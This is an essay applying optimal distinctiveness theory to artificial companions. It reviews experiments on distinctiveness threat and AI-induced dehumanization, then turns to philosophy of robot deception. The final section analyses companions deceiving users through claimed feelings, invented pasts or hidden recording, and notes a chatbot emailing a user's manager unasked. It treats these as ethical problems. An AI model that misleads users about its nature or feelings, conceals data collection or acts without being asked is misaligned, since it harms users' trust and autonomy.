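The American social psychologist Marilynn Brewer published optimal distinctiveness theory in 1991 to explain why people feel loyal to some groups and not to others. It looks more useful to a designer than the uncanny valley because it seems to describe a best amount of similarity, while the uncanny valley, if it exists, is a reason to avoid one range of human-likeness. But it takes several extra premises to get from Brewer's theory to the advice that a companion should be similar enough to people to feel welcome and different enough not to intrude.

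### Two opposing needs

Brewer argued in *The Social Self* (1991) that most theories of the self neglected the groups people belong to. A woman may think of herself as patient or shy, but also as a nurse or a Catholic. According to Brewer, two needs govern which of these group identities people take up. The need for inclusion is the desire to belong with others and resemble them, and people who have too little inclusion risk isolation and stigma. The need for differentiation is the desire to be distinct from others, without which people have nothing to define themselves by.

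Satisfying the need to belong arouses the need to be distinct, and vice versa. A new student at a university of forty thousand may be glad at first just to be a student there. After a month, that does little to set her apart because nearly everyone she meets is a student too, so she joins the sailing club. The club gives her the company of other sailors and distinguishes her from, say, the runners. *Agent-based modeling as a tool for studying social identity processes* (Pickett, Smaldino and colleagues, 2011) uses sailing enthusiasts as its example of a group that meets both needs. If the club shrank to three people, she would feel cut off and look for a larger group.

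She doesn't have to stand out among the sailors, because the boundary between the club and everyone else already makes her distinctive. This is why groups of middling inclusiveness should attract the most loyalty. "Middling" here means well under half the population. *Optimal Distinctiveness Signals Membership Trust* gives 20% as an example of a sufficiently small minority and contrasts it with a "mere" minority of 45%. It predicts that members of the smaller group will seem more trustworthy, even to people who know nothing else about them.

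Brewer gives an evolutionary explanation for these needs. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Sense of Belonging* summarises her view that groups have an optimal size, and that the advantages and disadvantages of larger and smaller groups shaped what individuals want. A larger group can offer more help, for example, but it also has more people to look after.

### A formal illustration

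*Theory Development with Agent-Based Models*, which uses Brewer's theory as its example, quotes the biologist J.B.S. Haldane's warning that verbal arguments are "insecure" without mathematics to support them. The equations below illustrate the theory in a simple form. They are not Brewer's and don't come from data.

Let *i* be the inclusiveness of a group, from 0 for a person alone to 1 for a category that includes everyone. Let *a* be the strength of a person's need for inclusion, and let *d* be the strength of her need for differentiation.

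Need for inclusion = *a*(1 − *i*)

Need for differentiation = *d* × *i*

The two are equal when *a*(1 − *i*) = *di*, which gives *i* = *a*/(*a* + *d*). For someone with *a* = 2 and *d* = 1, the balance is at 2/3. A lonelier person might have *a* = 4 and the same *d*, which puts the balance at 4/5.

| Inclusiveness (*i*) | Need for inclusion, *a* = 2 | Need for inclusion, *a* = 4 | Need for differentiation, *d* = 1 |
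|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In a group at 0.25, the less lonely person needs inclusion six times as much as differentiation, so she looks for a larger group. At 0.8 she needs differentiation twice as much as inclusion, so she looks for a smaller one. The lonelier person is content at 0.8, but only relatively, because both needs have a strength of 0.80 at her balance point, compared with 0.67 at the other person's.

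In this formulation, the balance point is best only on the assumption that a person responds to whichever need is stronger at the moment, as someone who is very hungry and slightly thirsty looks for food first. If the less lonely person instead wanted to minimize her total unmet need, she would join a group that includes everybody and put up with being indistinct. Her needs add up to only 1 in that group, compared with 1.33 at her balance point.

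The horizontal scale, *i*, measures how many people a group takes in, and the lonelier person in the example wants a bigger club. A designer could also misuse the scale by relabeling *i* as human-likeness and concluding that lonely people need more human-like companions.

### Experiments on groups

*In-Group Identification as a Function of Depersonalization, Distinctiveness, and Status* describes a 1993 laboratory experiment in which Brewer and two colleagues created artificial groups. They told each participant that he or she was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", and that one category contained most college students and the other a minority. They also gave the categories different status through feedback about test performance. Half of the participants had first read confidentiality instructions designed to make them feel anonymous and interchangeable, which should arouse the need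 for differentiation.

Participants who had been made to feel anonymous and interchangeable valued belonging to a minority more than belonging to a majority, and status made no difference to them. The other participants rated their own group more favourably when it was the majority and when it had high status. The researchers had predicted this pattern, and it means that people don't always prefer small groups.

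In *The Impact of Assimilation and Differentiation Needs on Perceived Group Importance*, Pickett, Silver and Brewer (2002) aroused people's needs for inclusion and differentiation in turn. A stronger need for inclusion led people to prefer more inclusive groups and to overestimate the size of their own, while a stronger need for differentiation had the opposite effects. So people may deal with an unmet need partly by changing how they see a group they already belong to.

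Other experiments have used more everyday choices. *The influence of assimilation and differentiation needs on sport team preferences* reports that Australian sport science students primed to want inclusion were more likely to name a local team as their favourite, while those primed to want differentiation tended more towards overseas teams. An overseas club can have far more supporters than a local one, so the students seem to have judged distinctiveness by the people around them. This fits Brewer's theory, in which a group's distinctiveness depends on the setting.

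In 2010, Leonardelli, Pickett and Brewer reviewed two decades of research on optimal distinctiveness. They say people resist identities that are too inclusive or too differentiating, and correct any drift away from the optimum. Pickett and Smaldino's group cites the review as evidence that the needs for inclusion and differentiation have profound effects on perception, judgement and behaviour. All three reviewers had helped to develop the theory, so their review is informed but not independent.

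Pickett and Smaldino's group points out that most of the evidence for a preference for distinctive groups comes from people's reports about groups they already belong to. Experimenters have usually raised one need or the other without measuring what happens at several levels of each. They have also generally held status constant, except in the 1993 experiment. The middle of the curve, where the optimum should be, has therefore been tested much less than the claim that each need pushes people in a particular direction.

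### What happens when everyone seeks the optimum

A theory about individuals doesn't establish whether a whole population can get what it wants. Pickett and colleagues compare this to traffic, where knowing that drivers like to go fast doesn't explain a jam. They therefore built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow a simple rule and affect one another. Smaldino led the work on the full version, published in 2012.

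Each simulated person belongs to one group and wants that group to make up a particular share of the population, such as 20%. One at a time, people switch to whichever group is closest to that share. Their choices don't produce five groups of 20%, even though that would suit everyone. In one example, 50 people start in six groups of eight or nine. A group of nine (18%) is closer to the target than a group of eight (16%), so people leave the smaller groups, which shrink and become even less attractive. The run ends with three groups of about a third of the population each.

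Nobody in those groups has the distinctiveness they wanted, but small groups are no better. A group of 17 is 14 percentage points too large, whereas a group of one would be 18 points too small. If *s* is the preferred share and the population is large, with plenty of groups to begin with, the number of groups that survive is

*k* = ⌊1/(2*s*)⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *s* = 0.2 this gives three groups, not five.

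The result changes when people see only their neighbours. In simulations with 2,500 people on a square grid, people on average came very close to what they wanted, provided that they wanted to be in a minority of less than about 30%. Some of these populations never settled. When each person saw only eight neighbours and wanted to be in a 26% minority, close to half of them switched groups at every step. *hipsters and the cool* asks why fashions keep changing in real life, when people could settle at a stable balance between conforming and standing out. Part of the answer may be that some populations keep switching, as this one did.

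The model is a problem for the claim that people reach equilibrium by correcting their own choices, but not for the claim that they have the two needs. The simulated people also can't found new groups, which would be the most natural solution. For example, a frustrated member of a large sailing club could start a dinghy section.

### Objections to the theory

The dinghy section illustrates a broader objection, which is that people can be distinctive inside a group. In 2004 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Jolanda Jetten described several ways to do this. Someone might join a group that prizes eccentricity, or one in which every member has a different job. If people can meet both needs this way, the size of the group matters much less than Brewer supposed.

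Chan, Berger and Van Boven found a similar pattern among consumers, who conform to their group on one feature of a product, such as the brand, and differ on another, such as the colour. *Optimal Distinctiveness Theory*, a chapter that covers the theory's uses in marketing, summarises their work. *Individuality within the group* adds that the wish to differ depends on the group. In a study with 86 participants, people with a high need for uniqueness avoided the brands most members of their group used, but only when the group was homogeneous and the product said something about who they were. These people were very similar to their group in one respect and different in another, rather than moderately similar overall.

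Another criticism is that the theory considers too few motives. *Relative importance of social needs in task group selection* (2005) argues that it ignores the need to care for others, which people express by trying to contribute to a group. This seems right about many groups. People who join a lifeboat crew, for example, are probably not motivated mainly by how few others belong to one. The omission would also matter for artificial companions, because their relationships with users are so one-sided.

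The theory is also hard to refute. Brewer holds that the balance between the two needs depends on culture, upbringing and recent experience, and that the setting determines how distinctive a group is. These qualifications are sensible, but they allow almost any preference to count as optimal after the fact. The illustration above has the same weakness, because any balance point between 0 and 1 corresponds to some ratio of *a* to *d*. A proper test has to measure or manipulate the needs first, as the laboratory experiments did. Looser applications are common. *The Influence of Group Competence on Individual Willingness to Join*, for example, uses the theory to predict that people prefer groups slightly more competent than they are, although Brewer's optimum concerns inclusiveness, not ability.

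### Three ways to extend the theory to companions

Applying the theory to companions is a bigger step than applying it to competence. A designer has to specify which group is involved, who belongs to it and who is seeking the balance. There are at least three ways to do this, and they lead to different experiments.

| Extension | Whose needs are involved | What a test would measure |
|---|---|---|
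| The companion belongs to the user's group | The user's | How strongly she identifies with a group that includes the companion |
| Humanity is a group with a boundary | Those of people who care about being human | Whether they reject machines, or stress human traits, as machines become more similar |
| The companion is a newcomer to a category | Those of an audience choosing among products | Whether it accepts and values a moderately unusual companion most |

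#### The companion as a member of the user's group

A companion might support its user's football club, share her religion or talk like someone from her profession. But for Brewer's theory to apply, the user has to regard it as a member of the group, and its membership has to affect how inclusive or distinctive the group feels to her. Her attachment to the companion also has to come from the shared group, not just from getting on well with it.

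It is doubtful that optimal distinctiveness theory applies to companions themselves. A companion that supports one user's small club will support a rival club with another user, so its loyalty does little to set either user apart. The evolutionary argument doesn't carry over either, because a chatbot doesn't compete for the group's food or owe anyone help in a drought. The theory fits much better when applied to the people who use a companion. A forum of Replika users is a fairly small group with a clear boundary, and its members might feel more loyal to one another if outsiders found their attachment to the chatbot strange. This would still be loyalty among people, so it doesn't show that the theory applies to machines.

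Brewer originally meant her theory to cover only large groups, whereas a user's bond with a companion is between two parties. Brewer (2007), in *Social Identity and Close Relationships*, extends the theory to close relationships, where the opposing needs are intimacy and autonomy, and to the individual, where they are similarity and uniqueness. This version, which comes closest to companions, suggests that a companion that is always available and affectionate could satisfy its user's need for intimacy but arouse her need for autonomy, so that she starts to find it smothering. The quantity to adjust would then be closeness, which is separate from human-likeness, since even an obviously mechanical companion could be too close if it messaged her forty times a day.

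Brewer also argues that belonging to groups and bonding with individuals are separate needs, like hunger and thirst. She cites a study of more than 2,500 students whose answers to a loneliness questionnaire fell into three related clusters: general isolation, a lack of close relationships and a lack of group connection. The "lonelier person" in the formal illustration lacks group connection, so joining a larger group might help her, but someone who misses having a close friend needs a bond with an individual.

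The two needs affect each other temporarily. Drinking a lot of water can dull hunger, and Brewer suggests that strong intimacy with one person can similarly make people less sensitive to whether they belong to a group. But she argues that plenty of one won't make up for a lack of the other in the long run. If an artificial companion supplies something like intimacy, that would be concerning because it could temporarily hide the lack of a group without remedying it. This is speculative, since her argument is about bonds between people.

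No published experiment seems to have tested optimal distinctiveness with artificial agents. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), an experiment with companion chatbots, found that users felt less connected when the chatbot covertly imitated their writing style. The paper attributes this to shifts in style that made the chatbot's personality seem incoherent, and recommends limiting such shifts and letting users control personalisation openly. The imitation might instead have threatened users' sense of uniqueness, which would make the result relevant to optimal distinctiveness. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could have one chatbot write in the user's style throughout and another keep just as consistently to a different style. If users still felt less connected to the one that wrote like them, similarity itself would be a more plausible cause.

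#### Humanity as a group guarding its boundary

On this view, the group is humanity, and a machine that becomes too similar to people threatens what sets them apart. Psychologists call the resulting discomfort distinctiveness threat. The idea belongs to the wider study of social identity. Brewer's theory explains which groups people choose, whereas distinctiveness threat concerns how people respond when another group starts to resemble their own.

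Extending the theory to machines only works if people think of themselves as human while dealing with a machine, and care about being human. Brewer's theory allows for this, since she says the frame of reference can range from the people at one gathering to all of humanity. But it also implies that humanity is usually a poor source of identity, because belonging to a group that includes everyone doesn't set anyone apart. Talking machines might change that by giving people something to be distinct from. They could make being human feel more special while they were noticeably different from people, but less special once they no longer were.

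How threatening a chatbot seems may also depend on which traits people think define humanity. Few people's sense of being human depends on answering the phone politely, so a chatbot could copy that without threatening anyone. A chatbot that claims to suffer or to love might be more threatening. Research on human groups suggests that people who don't care much about being part of humanity should be less bothered.

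If similarity is threatening, the threat might grow steadily as machines become more human-like, or it might peak at moderate similarity. *Defining dimensions of distinctiveness* (1998) set out to test the second pattern between human groups, in which people work hardest to set their group apart when the other group is moderately distinct. The other group must be different enough to seem separate and similar enough for the comparison to matter. If the same holds for machines, an agent nobody could distinguish from a person might provoke less resistance than one that was fairly similar, as long as people saw no boundary to defend.

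Researchers have tested this extension on artificial agents more than they have tested the others, mostly with robots. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), for instance, people expected to feel less comfortable with the same image when they thought it showed a robot than when they thought it showed a human. Such findings concern attitudes to machines as a class, and a person may dislike the idea of human-like machines but still be fond of the one she talks to.

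#### The companion as a newcomer to a category

*Optimal distinctiveness* (Zhao and Glynn, 2022) describes how the theory began as an account of how individuals see themselves and spread to organisations and beyond. In the version management researchers use, a new company has to resemble existing ones enough for customers and investors to accept it as legitimate, but differ enough to be worth choosing and to avoid competing directly with everyone else.

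David Deephouse made an influential case for such a balance in 1999, using data on commercial banks in Minneapolis and St Paul. Banks whose mix of assets differed moderately from their competitors' performed better than those whose mix was very similar or very different. In 2017 Eric Zhao and colleagues argued against one fixed balance point. They said that firms can conform or differ in several ways and have several audiences to satisfy, and that the best combination changes over time.

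This version is the easiest to apply to a companion because it already concerns how a new thing should compare with what people know. It requires that the audience judge the companion as a member of some category, that similarity to the category make it acceptable, and that difference make it valuable. The designer also has to know which category the audience has in mind. A companion with an invented childhood is conventional if users compare it with human friends, but it might be unusual if they compare it with ChatGPT. A blunt, openly mechanical companion would be the reverse. Without a fixed category, the advice to be "moderately different" could be used to justify either design.

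If the category is "someone to talk to after a bad day", Zhao's argument about separate dimensions is more useful than the idea of a single balance point. The companion could be conventional in how it treats the woman whose manager humiliated her, by listening, remembering what she said and keeping it private. It could differ by being available at three in the morning, never needing comfort in return and saying plainly that it is a machine. This design is reasonable, but an experiment would have to show that users value these differences rather than merely tolerate them.

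No one appears to have tested the organisational version directly on companions either. One experiment found that a moderate level of relationship-seeking behaviour appealed to people most. This is consistent with optimal distinctiveness, but a preference for a moderate level could have many causes other than a need to belong.

This version of optimal distinctiveness also uses the wrong measure of success for companions. Deephouse judged banks by their earnings, and by that standard a companion succeeds if people choose it and keep paying. But a lonely user might pay for years for a companion that leaves her no less lonely, so the balance between similarity and difference that wins customers may not be the one that is good for them.

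## When machines come too close to people

An android can make people uneasy in two ways that are easy to confuse. They may find its face creepy, as the uncanny valley hypothesis predicts. Or they may find the face pleasant but worry that being human will count for less if machines can look like this. This worry, called distinctiveness threat, concerns the standing of a group, whereas the uncanny valley is a reaction to a single agent. A limp, cold prosthetic hand, for example, can be creepy without making humanity seem less special.

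The two ideas also lead to different predictions about a perfect copy. On Mori's curve, liking recovers at full human-likeness, so people should like an android they can't tell from a healthy person. If similarity itself threatens people, they should object to that android more than to any other, as long as they know it's an android.

Most experiments can't separate these predictions, because their most human-like robots are slightly imperfect copies of people, and both ideas predict a bad reaction to those. *Anti Robot Speciesism* used a more informative design, which showed people the same picture but varied what they believed about it. People expected to feel less comfortable with what they believed was a robot. A badly made face can't explain that difference, although people may also have worried that the robot would malfunction.

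### Pictures of robots

In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) took the idea of distinctiveness threat from research on human groups and predicted that androids would worry people more than robots that were obviously machines.

In their first study, 182 Italians each looked at two photographs of one robot, which was either mechanical (such as a robot snake), humanoid (with a head and limbs but a visibly artificial body) or an android. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with four statements about damage to humanity: that the robot lessened the value of human existence, could harm relations between people, could easily be used for evil and would soon control humans.

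In the second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three types. They also rated three statements about distinctiveness, for example that this type of robot "blurs the boundaries between human beings and machines".

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks human, Study 1 | 1.22 | 2.15 | 4.91 |
| Damage to humanity, Study 1 | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
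| Damage to humanity, Study 2 | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| Blurs the boundary, Study 2 | 1.73 | 2.72 | 4.47 |

Perceived damage rose with human-likeness in both studies. In Study 1, there was a fairly large gap between androids and mechanical robots, about three quarters of a standard deviation, but the gap between humanoids and mechanical robots was not quite significant (*p* = 0.08). In Study 2, all the differences were significant.

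The ratings are less alarming than the word "threat" suggests. On the scale, 4 means "neither agree nor disagree", so people in Study 1 on average disagreed that androids would damage humanity, and the students in Study 2 averaged just above neutral. The students had also seen every robot on one page before they began, which made it easy to compare the types and perhaps to guess what the researchers expected. The four statements also cover several fears. Someone could think that criminals will misuse androids without feeling any less special as a human, although Ferrari and colleagues report a similar pattern for each statement.

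They also tried to show why androids worried people, using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a third variable. In Study 1, the effect of robot type on perceived damage was explained by how human the robot looked, but not by how much feeling people attributed to it. In Study 2, the blurring of the boundary explained part of the effect, but robot type still mattered after the researchers controlled for it.

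This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one of the three statements used to measure human appearance was that the robot looks "too much like a human". That is already a complaint, so people who disliked a robot for any reason would tend to score high on both measures. More generally, the researchers chose which robots people saw but did not control how much those robots seemed to blur the boundary. A student who distrusts technology might agree that androids blur the boundary and that they are dangerous, without either belief causing the other.

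People rated the humanoids as the most robot-like of the three types, ahead of the mechanical robots (6.23 against 5.07). Arms, legs and a face apparently fit the popular idea of a robot, so designers can give a companion a roughly human shape without anyone mistaking it for a person.

### The comparison with impostors

Ferrari and colleagues compare androids to impostors, people who publicly claim to belong to a group without meeting its criteria, such as a self-described vegetarian who eats meat. Groups tend to treat exposed impostors harshly. In one study they cite, gay participants thought that a straight man who claimed to be gay blurred a boundary that mattered to them. On this view, an android's ability to pass as human weakens the meaning of being human, even though the android doesn't decide to pass.

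The comparison to an impostor fits some companions much better than others. A person who chats for weeks with someone she met online and then learns that it was a chatbot has met something like an impostor, whether or not the deception wronged her. A Replika user has not. Her companion may talk like a person, but she downloaded an app and knows what it is, so it isn't passing as a member of the group.

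If the problem is that robots can pass as human, a visible mark should help, and Ferrari and colleagues suggest a tattoo or distinctive clothing. They doubt that this would be enough, because a mixture of human and mechanical features may disturb people even when they know they are looking at a robot. A robot's place in society can matter as well as its appearance. They describe a survey in which people responded badly to imagined robots that had citizenship or graded pupils' tests.

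### Does an apparent mind add to the threat?

A text companion has no body, so it matters whether people feel threatened by human looks or by an apparently human mind. In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2021) repeated the earlier work in three studies with 55, 60 and 67 participants, mostly women of about 19 at a Dutch university. In the second and third studies, they also measured how much participants attributed Gray and Wegner's two capacities, agency and experience, to each robot.

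The findings about appearance were consistent across all three studies. In each, the blurring of the boundary between people and machines accounted for the link between robot type and perceived damage, and the researchers found no significant remaining effect of robot type. With samples this small, they could easily have missed one.

The findings about minds were inconsistent. Müller and colleagues tested whether the agency or experience people attributed to robots explained why one type of robot blurred the boundary more than another. They found evidence that it did in one of six comparisons in the second study and three of six in the third, which used different pictures. People who attributed more mind to a robot tended to see it as more damaging, but only seven of the twelve correlations were significant, and the largest was 0.49. The researchers conclude that similarity of mind is less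 threatening than similarity of appearance.

That conclusion may not hold for companions. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that a photograph gives people hardly any reason to think a robot can plan or feel, whereas every message from a chatbot gives its user some apparent evidence of a mind.

Written descriptions partly avoid this problem. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 people, describing an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient did more than describing it as autonomous to make people attribute a mind to it and give moral consideration to AI. Autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening, while the effect of sentience on threat was inconsistent.

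This is somewhat surprising given Gray and Wegner's claim that apparent feeling is what unnerves people, but the measures differ. A machine that seems to feel may be eerie without seeming dangerous, and people can feel threatened by autonomous AI because they fear losing control rather than their distinctiveness. If the result applies to companions, a chatbot that says it missed its user would alarm her less than one that emails her manager without being asked.

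### Redefining what is human

People can respond to this threat by rejecting machines, but they can also change their idea of what makes humans special. Ferrari and colleagues give the example of chess, which stopped seeming typically human once machines could play it.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. The first had 240 participants in three groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT had achieved a remarkable level of agency, another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and the third read nothing. All three groups then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

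The average was 4.65 for people who had read about highly capable robots, 5.20 for those who had read about limited ones and 5.01 for those who had read nothing. The two reading groups differed by 0.59 standard deviations. In the second experiment, with 350 people, reading about capable robots again made agency seem less essential to humans, but did not significantly change how essential people thought feelings were.

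The wording of the question makes this hard to interpret. Someone who has just learned that robots can plan may move her answer towards the middle because planning now seems essential to robots too, even if she still thinks it matters just as much in people.

Xu and colleagues believe that distinctiveness threat causes the change. Their second experiment shows how a mediation analysis divides up an effect:

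*c* = *c*′ + *ab*

−0.42 = −0.34 + (1.01 × −0.08)

Here *c* is the total effect of reading about capable robots on the rated importance of agency. Reading about them raised distinctiveness threat by 1.01 points (*a*), and each extra point of threat was associated with a drop of 0.08 in the importance of agency (*b*). The product of *a* and *b* is the part of the effect explained by threat, only about a fifth of the total. The rest (*c*′) has some other explanation, possibly the one about the wording.

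In the third experiment, Xu and colleagues varied the threat directly, which is a better test of causation. All 330 participants read about progress in robotics. Half then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to show human-like agency, and half read that robots produce this behaviour by fundamentally different mechanisms. The threat ratings differed a lot (5.66 against 4.02), but the importance participants gave to agency differed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of threat, because the two passages also described robots' abilities differently.

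In an earlier American study, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article about either AI or trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seemed to lack, such as personality, morality and relationships. The Chinese participants instead treated what machines could do as less essential to being human. Xu and colleagues think the experimental materials may explain the difference, since both of their groups read about robots, while one of the American groups read about trees.

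Both responses keep some distance between people and machines, but they rely on machines lacking something. Artificial companions make this harder because they imitate the qualities people use to set themselves apart. If a chatbot can convincingly discuss its feelings and maintain a relationship, people have fewer distinctively human qualities left to claim, though they can still insist that the chatbot's feelings aren't real.

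### When people start to seem more like machines

Redefining humanity keeps people special, but *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) describes an opposite process, in which a machine that seems emotionally capable makes real people seem less human.

Kim and McGill base their explanation on research into how a single example affects judgements about a whole category. People who have just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trust politicians in general less. Psychologists call this assimilation. Kim and McGill argue that a machine with apparent feelings seems human enough that people judge it together with humanity. This raises their view of the machine, but it also lowers their view of people, because they still attribute less mind to the machine than to a person.

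They tested this in five online experiments, all preregistered, which means they recorded their plans beforehand. In the table, *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations, and a positive value means that the more emotional machine led to worse views or treatment of people.

| People | More emotional machine and comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | A robot dancing; the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 against 2.64 (*d* = 0.38) |
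| 451 in all | The same videos, with ordinary abilities | Dehumanisation of people in general (1 to 7) | 3.32 against 2.99 (*d* = 0.32) |
| | The same videos, with X-ray and infrared vision | The same | 2.83 against 3.16 (*d* = −0.37) |
| 651 in all | A therapy program; a program that summarises surveys | The same | 3.12 against 2.86 (*d* = 0.21) |
| 280 | An article praising AI's emotional abilities; one stressing their limits | Choosing an Amazon gift card after reading about its warehouses | 65% against 52% |
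| 331 | A customer-service assistant that adapts to feelings; one that summarises customer details | Giving a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of human staff | 37% against 50% |

The harsh working conditions were meal-replacement shakes instead of meals, capsule-sized bedrooms and wristbands that tracked every movement. The last two experiments are the most persuasive because participants' choices had real, though small, consequences.

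The dancing robot with X-ray vision led people to see others as more human, apparently because it was too unlike a person to share a category with one. If the dehumanising effect came merely from feeling inferior to machines, this more powerful robot should have strengthened it. Intelligence alone didn't have the dehumanising effect either. In the third experiment, Kim and McGill also described a medical diagnosis program that was clever but not emotional, and people's view of humanity was about the same as with the survey program (2.92 against 2.86).

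In the fourth experiment, participants rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a mature human being. Those who had read about AI's emotional abilities rated AI 14 points higher than the other group did (41 compared with 27), but rated the stranger only 5 points lower (78 compared with 83, *d* = 0.27).

There are reasons to be cautious about these experiments. In the dancing experiment, participants rated the robot's capacity for feeling at 1.76 out of 7, compared with 1.45 for parkour, so hardly anyone thought it felt much. In the gift-card experiment, the article about AI's limits also said that machines lack the "intrinsic human empathy" needed for deep connection. The groups may have differed because this praise for people raised the stranger's rating, not because the other article lowered it. The experiment with the therapy program is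 less open to this objection, but its effect was the smallest.

All the effects are small to moderate, and Kim and McGill measured them within minutes of people watching a video or reading a few paragraphs. They deliberately left out androids. They suspect that a very human-looking robot might threaten people enough to make them defend humanity, which would reverse the effect. That would reconcile their findings with the work on distinctiveness threat, but nobody has yet shown at what point one process gives way to the other.

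LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* passes on advice that companies should emphasise what AI can do that people can't, and remind customers when they are dealing with a real person.

### From brief encounters to companions

The two lines of research trace the problem to different features of a companion. In the robot studies, a human appearance was the main source of threat, so a text chatbot should cause relatively little. In Kim and McGill's experiments, the problem came from apparent emotional ability, which companion apps display a great deal of. A text companion might therefore not threaten its user's sense of being human but still slightly lower her opinion of other people.

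Almost none of this evidence comes from people who use companions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is an exception. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships.

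Participants who saw Replika as more human-like reported more positive effects on their dealings with family and friends, and by the last day the correlation was 0.71. This is the opposite of what one might expect if seeing a mind in a machine made people treat others worse. But participants judged the chatbot's influence themselves, and people who are fond of it may give it too much credit. On a separate questionnaire about their social lives, those who saw it as more human-like scored no better or worse.

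The trial doesn't refute Kim and McGill. Guingrich and Graziano asked about friends and family, whereas Kim and McGill were mostly concerned with workers the participants would never meet. A person can grow closer to her sister and still be impatient with a call-centre operator. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would also probably have missed average effects as small as most of those in the table.

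The threat may fade as people grow familiar with human-like machines. Santoro and Monin, who ran the study with the article about trees, wonder whether people will get used to advances in AI and stop revising their idea of humanity. Meeting a robot may also be more pleasant than judging its photograph. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which 24 people met Geminoid HI-1, a very human-like android, and 45 of their 70 comments included something positive. But they met it only once, and people who enjoy talking to one android may not want to see thousands of them.

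Getting used to companions might not reduce assimilation in the same way and could even increase it. According to Kim and McGill, a machine affects people's view of humanity most when it seems like a fairly ordinary member of the category. Someone who has talked to the same warm, attentive chatbot every evening for a year may no longer notice anything strange about it.

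## When human-likeness becomes deception

A common moral objection to artificial companions is that their human-likeness deceives users into believing things that aren't true. This differs from finding an android creepy or feeling that it makes being human less special, because someone can have either reaction without being wrong about what the android is.

### What counts as deception

Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. Thomas Carson roughly defines it as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception. Sissela Bok thinks lying requires intention but deceiving doesn't, so a person who passes on false information in good faith deceives the listener without lying.

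In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) side with Bok and start from the person who ends up with the false belief. Care homes give baby dolls to some people with dementia, and many of them come to think the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some are prepared to give up their own bed for it. The toymakers did not intend this. A robot can likewise lead people to believe that it cares about them, whatever its designers intended.

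One reply is that this counts too much as deception. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper count a robot as deceptive only if its makers intentionally get people to believe that it is a real human or animal, which seldom happens. They see no deception in Paro, a furry robot seal for older people, because it can comfort them even if they don't believe it is a real seal. But their standard doesn't cover false beliefs about a robot's feelings, such as those of a man who knows that Paro is a machine but thinks it is fond of him.

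Intention matters more when assigning blame. The Sharkeys cite Andreas Matthias, who argues that when a machine says "I love you", its makers may not intend the deception but can foresee it. A workable definition, then, is that a companion deceives a user if its design or conduct causes her to believe something false about it, and its makers are to blame if they intended this or should have foreseen it. Blame also depends on the harm. The Sharkeys don't think all deception is wrong, and would judge it by its likely effects on individuals and society.

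Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, adds that a deceptive signal breaks the expectations people normally attach to it and serves some ulterior end. He distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception by what the signal is about:

- External state deception concerns the world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or feeling that it lacks.
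- Hidden state deception conceals something the robot does have. In one example, a robot looks away from its user while a hidden camera goes on recording.

Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and calls it a form of betrayal. A clear example would be a companion that promised to keep a secret while its maker mined the conversation for advertising. The deception would be just as bad if the companion had no human qualities.

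### What it is and what it feels

People can be wrong about what a companion is, or about what it feels. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit post from about 2022 whose writer knew that Replika was a program but worried about what would happen to the companion if their conversations stopped, and imagined it curled up in a corner of its virtual space forever. Telling this person that Replika was an AI would not have corrected the mistake about its feelings.

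Willing pretence involves neither mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a ship's captain knows that there is no ship.

| What the companion does | What she might falsely believe | Is it deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "yes" when she sincerely asks if it is human | That it is a person | Yes, if she believes it |
| Describes its childhood | That it has a past, and so may be a person | Yes, unless she takes it as fiction |
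| Says "I missed you" | That it felt her absence | Often, even if she knows it is a machine |
| Sighs in a synthetic voice | That it is tired, or sad for her | Usually not |
| Claims to be a captain in a role-play she asked for | Nothing | No, until she steps out of the story |

A chatbot's "I missed you" may not be deceptive, because people also say it out of politeness. Danaher describes work by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell on conversations in which truth isn't the only aim. Asked about a friend's bad poem, a person might say, "You must have put a lot of work into it." A user could likewise hear "I missed you" as "welcome back". Taken literally, though, the statement is false if the chatbot runs only when someone writes to it. Such a chatbot does nothing between conversations, so it can't have missed the user, whether or not machines can have feelings.

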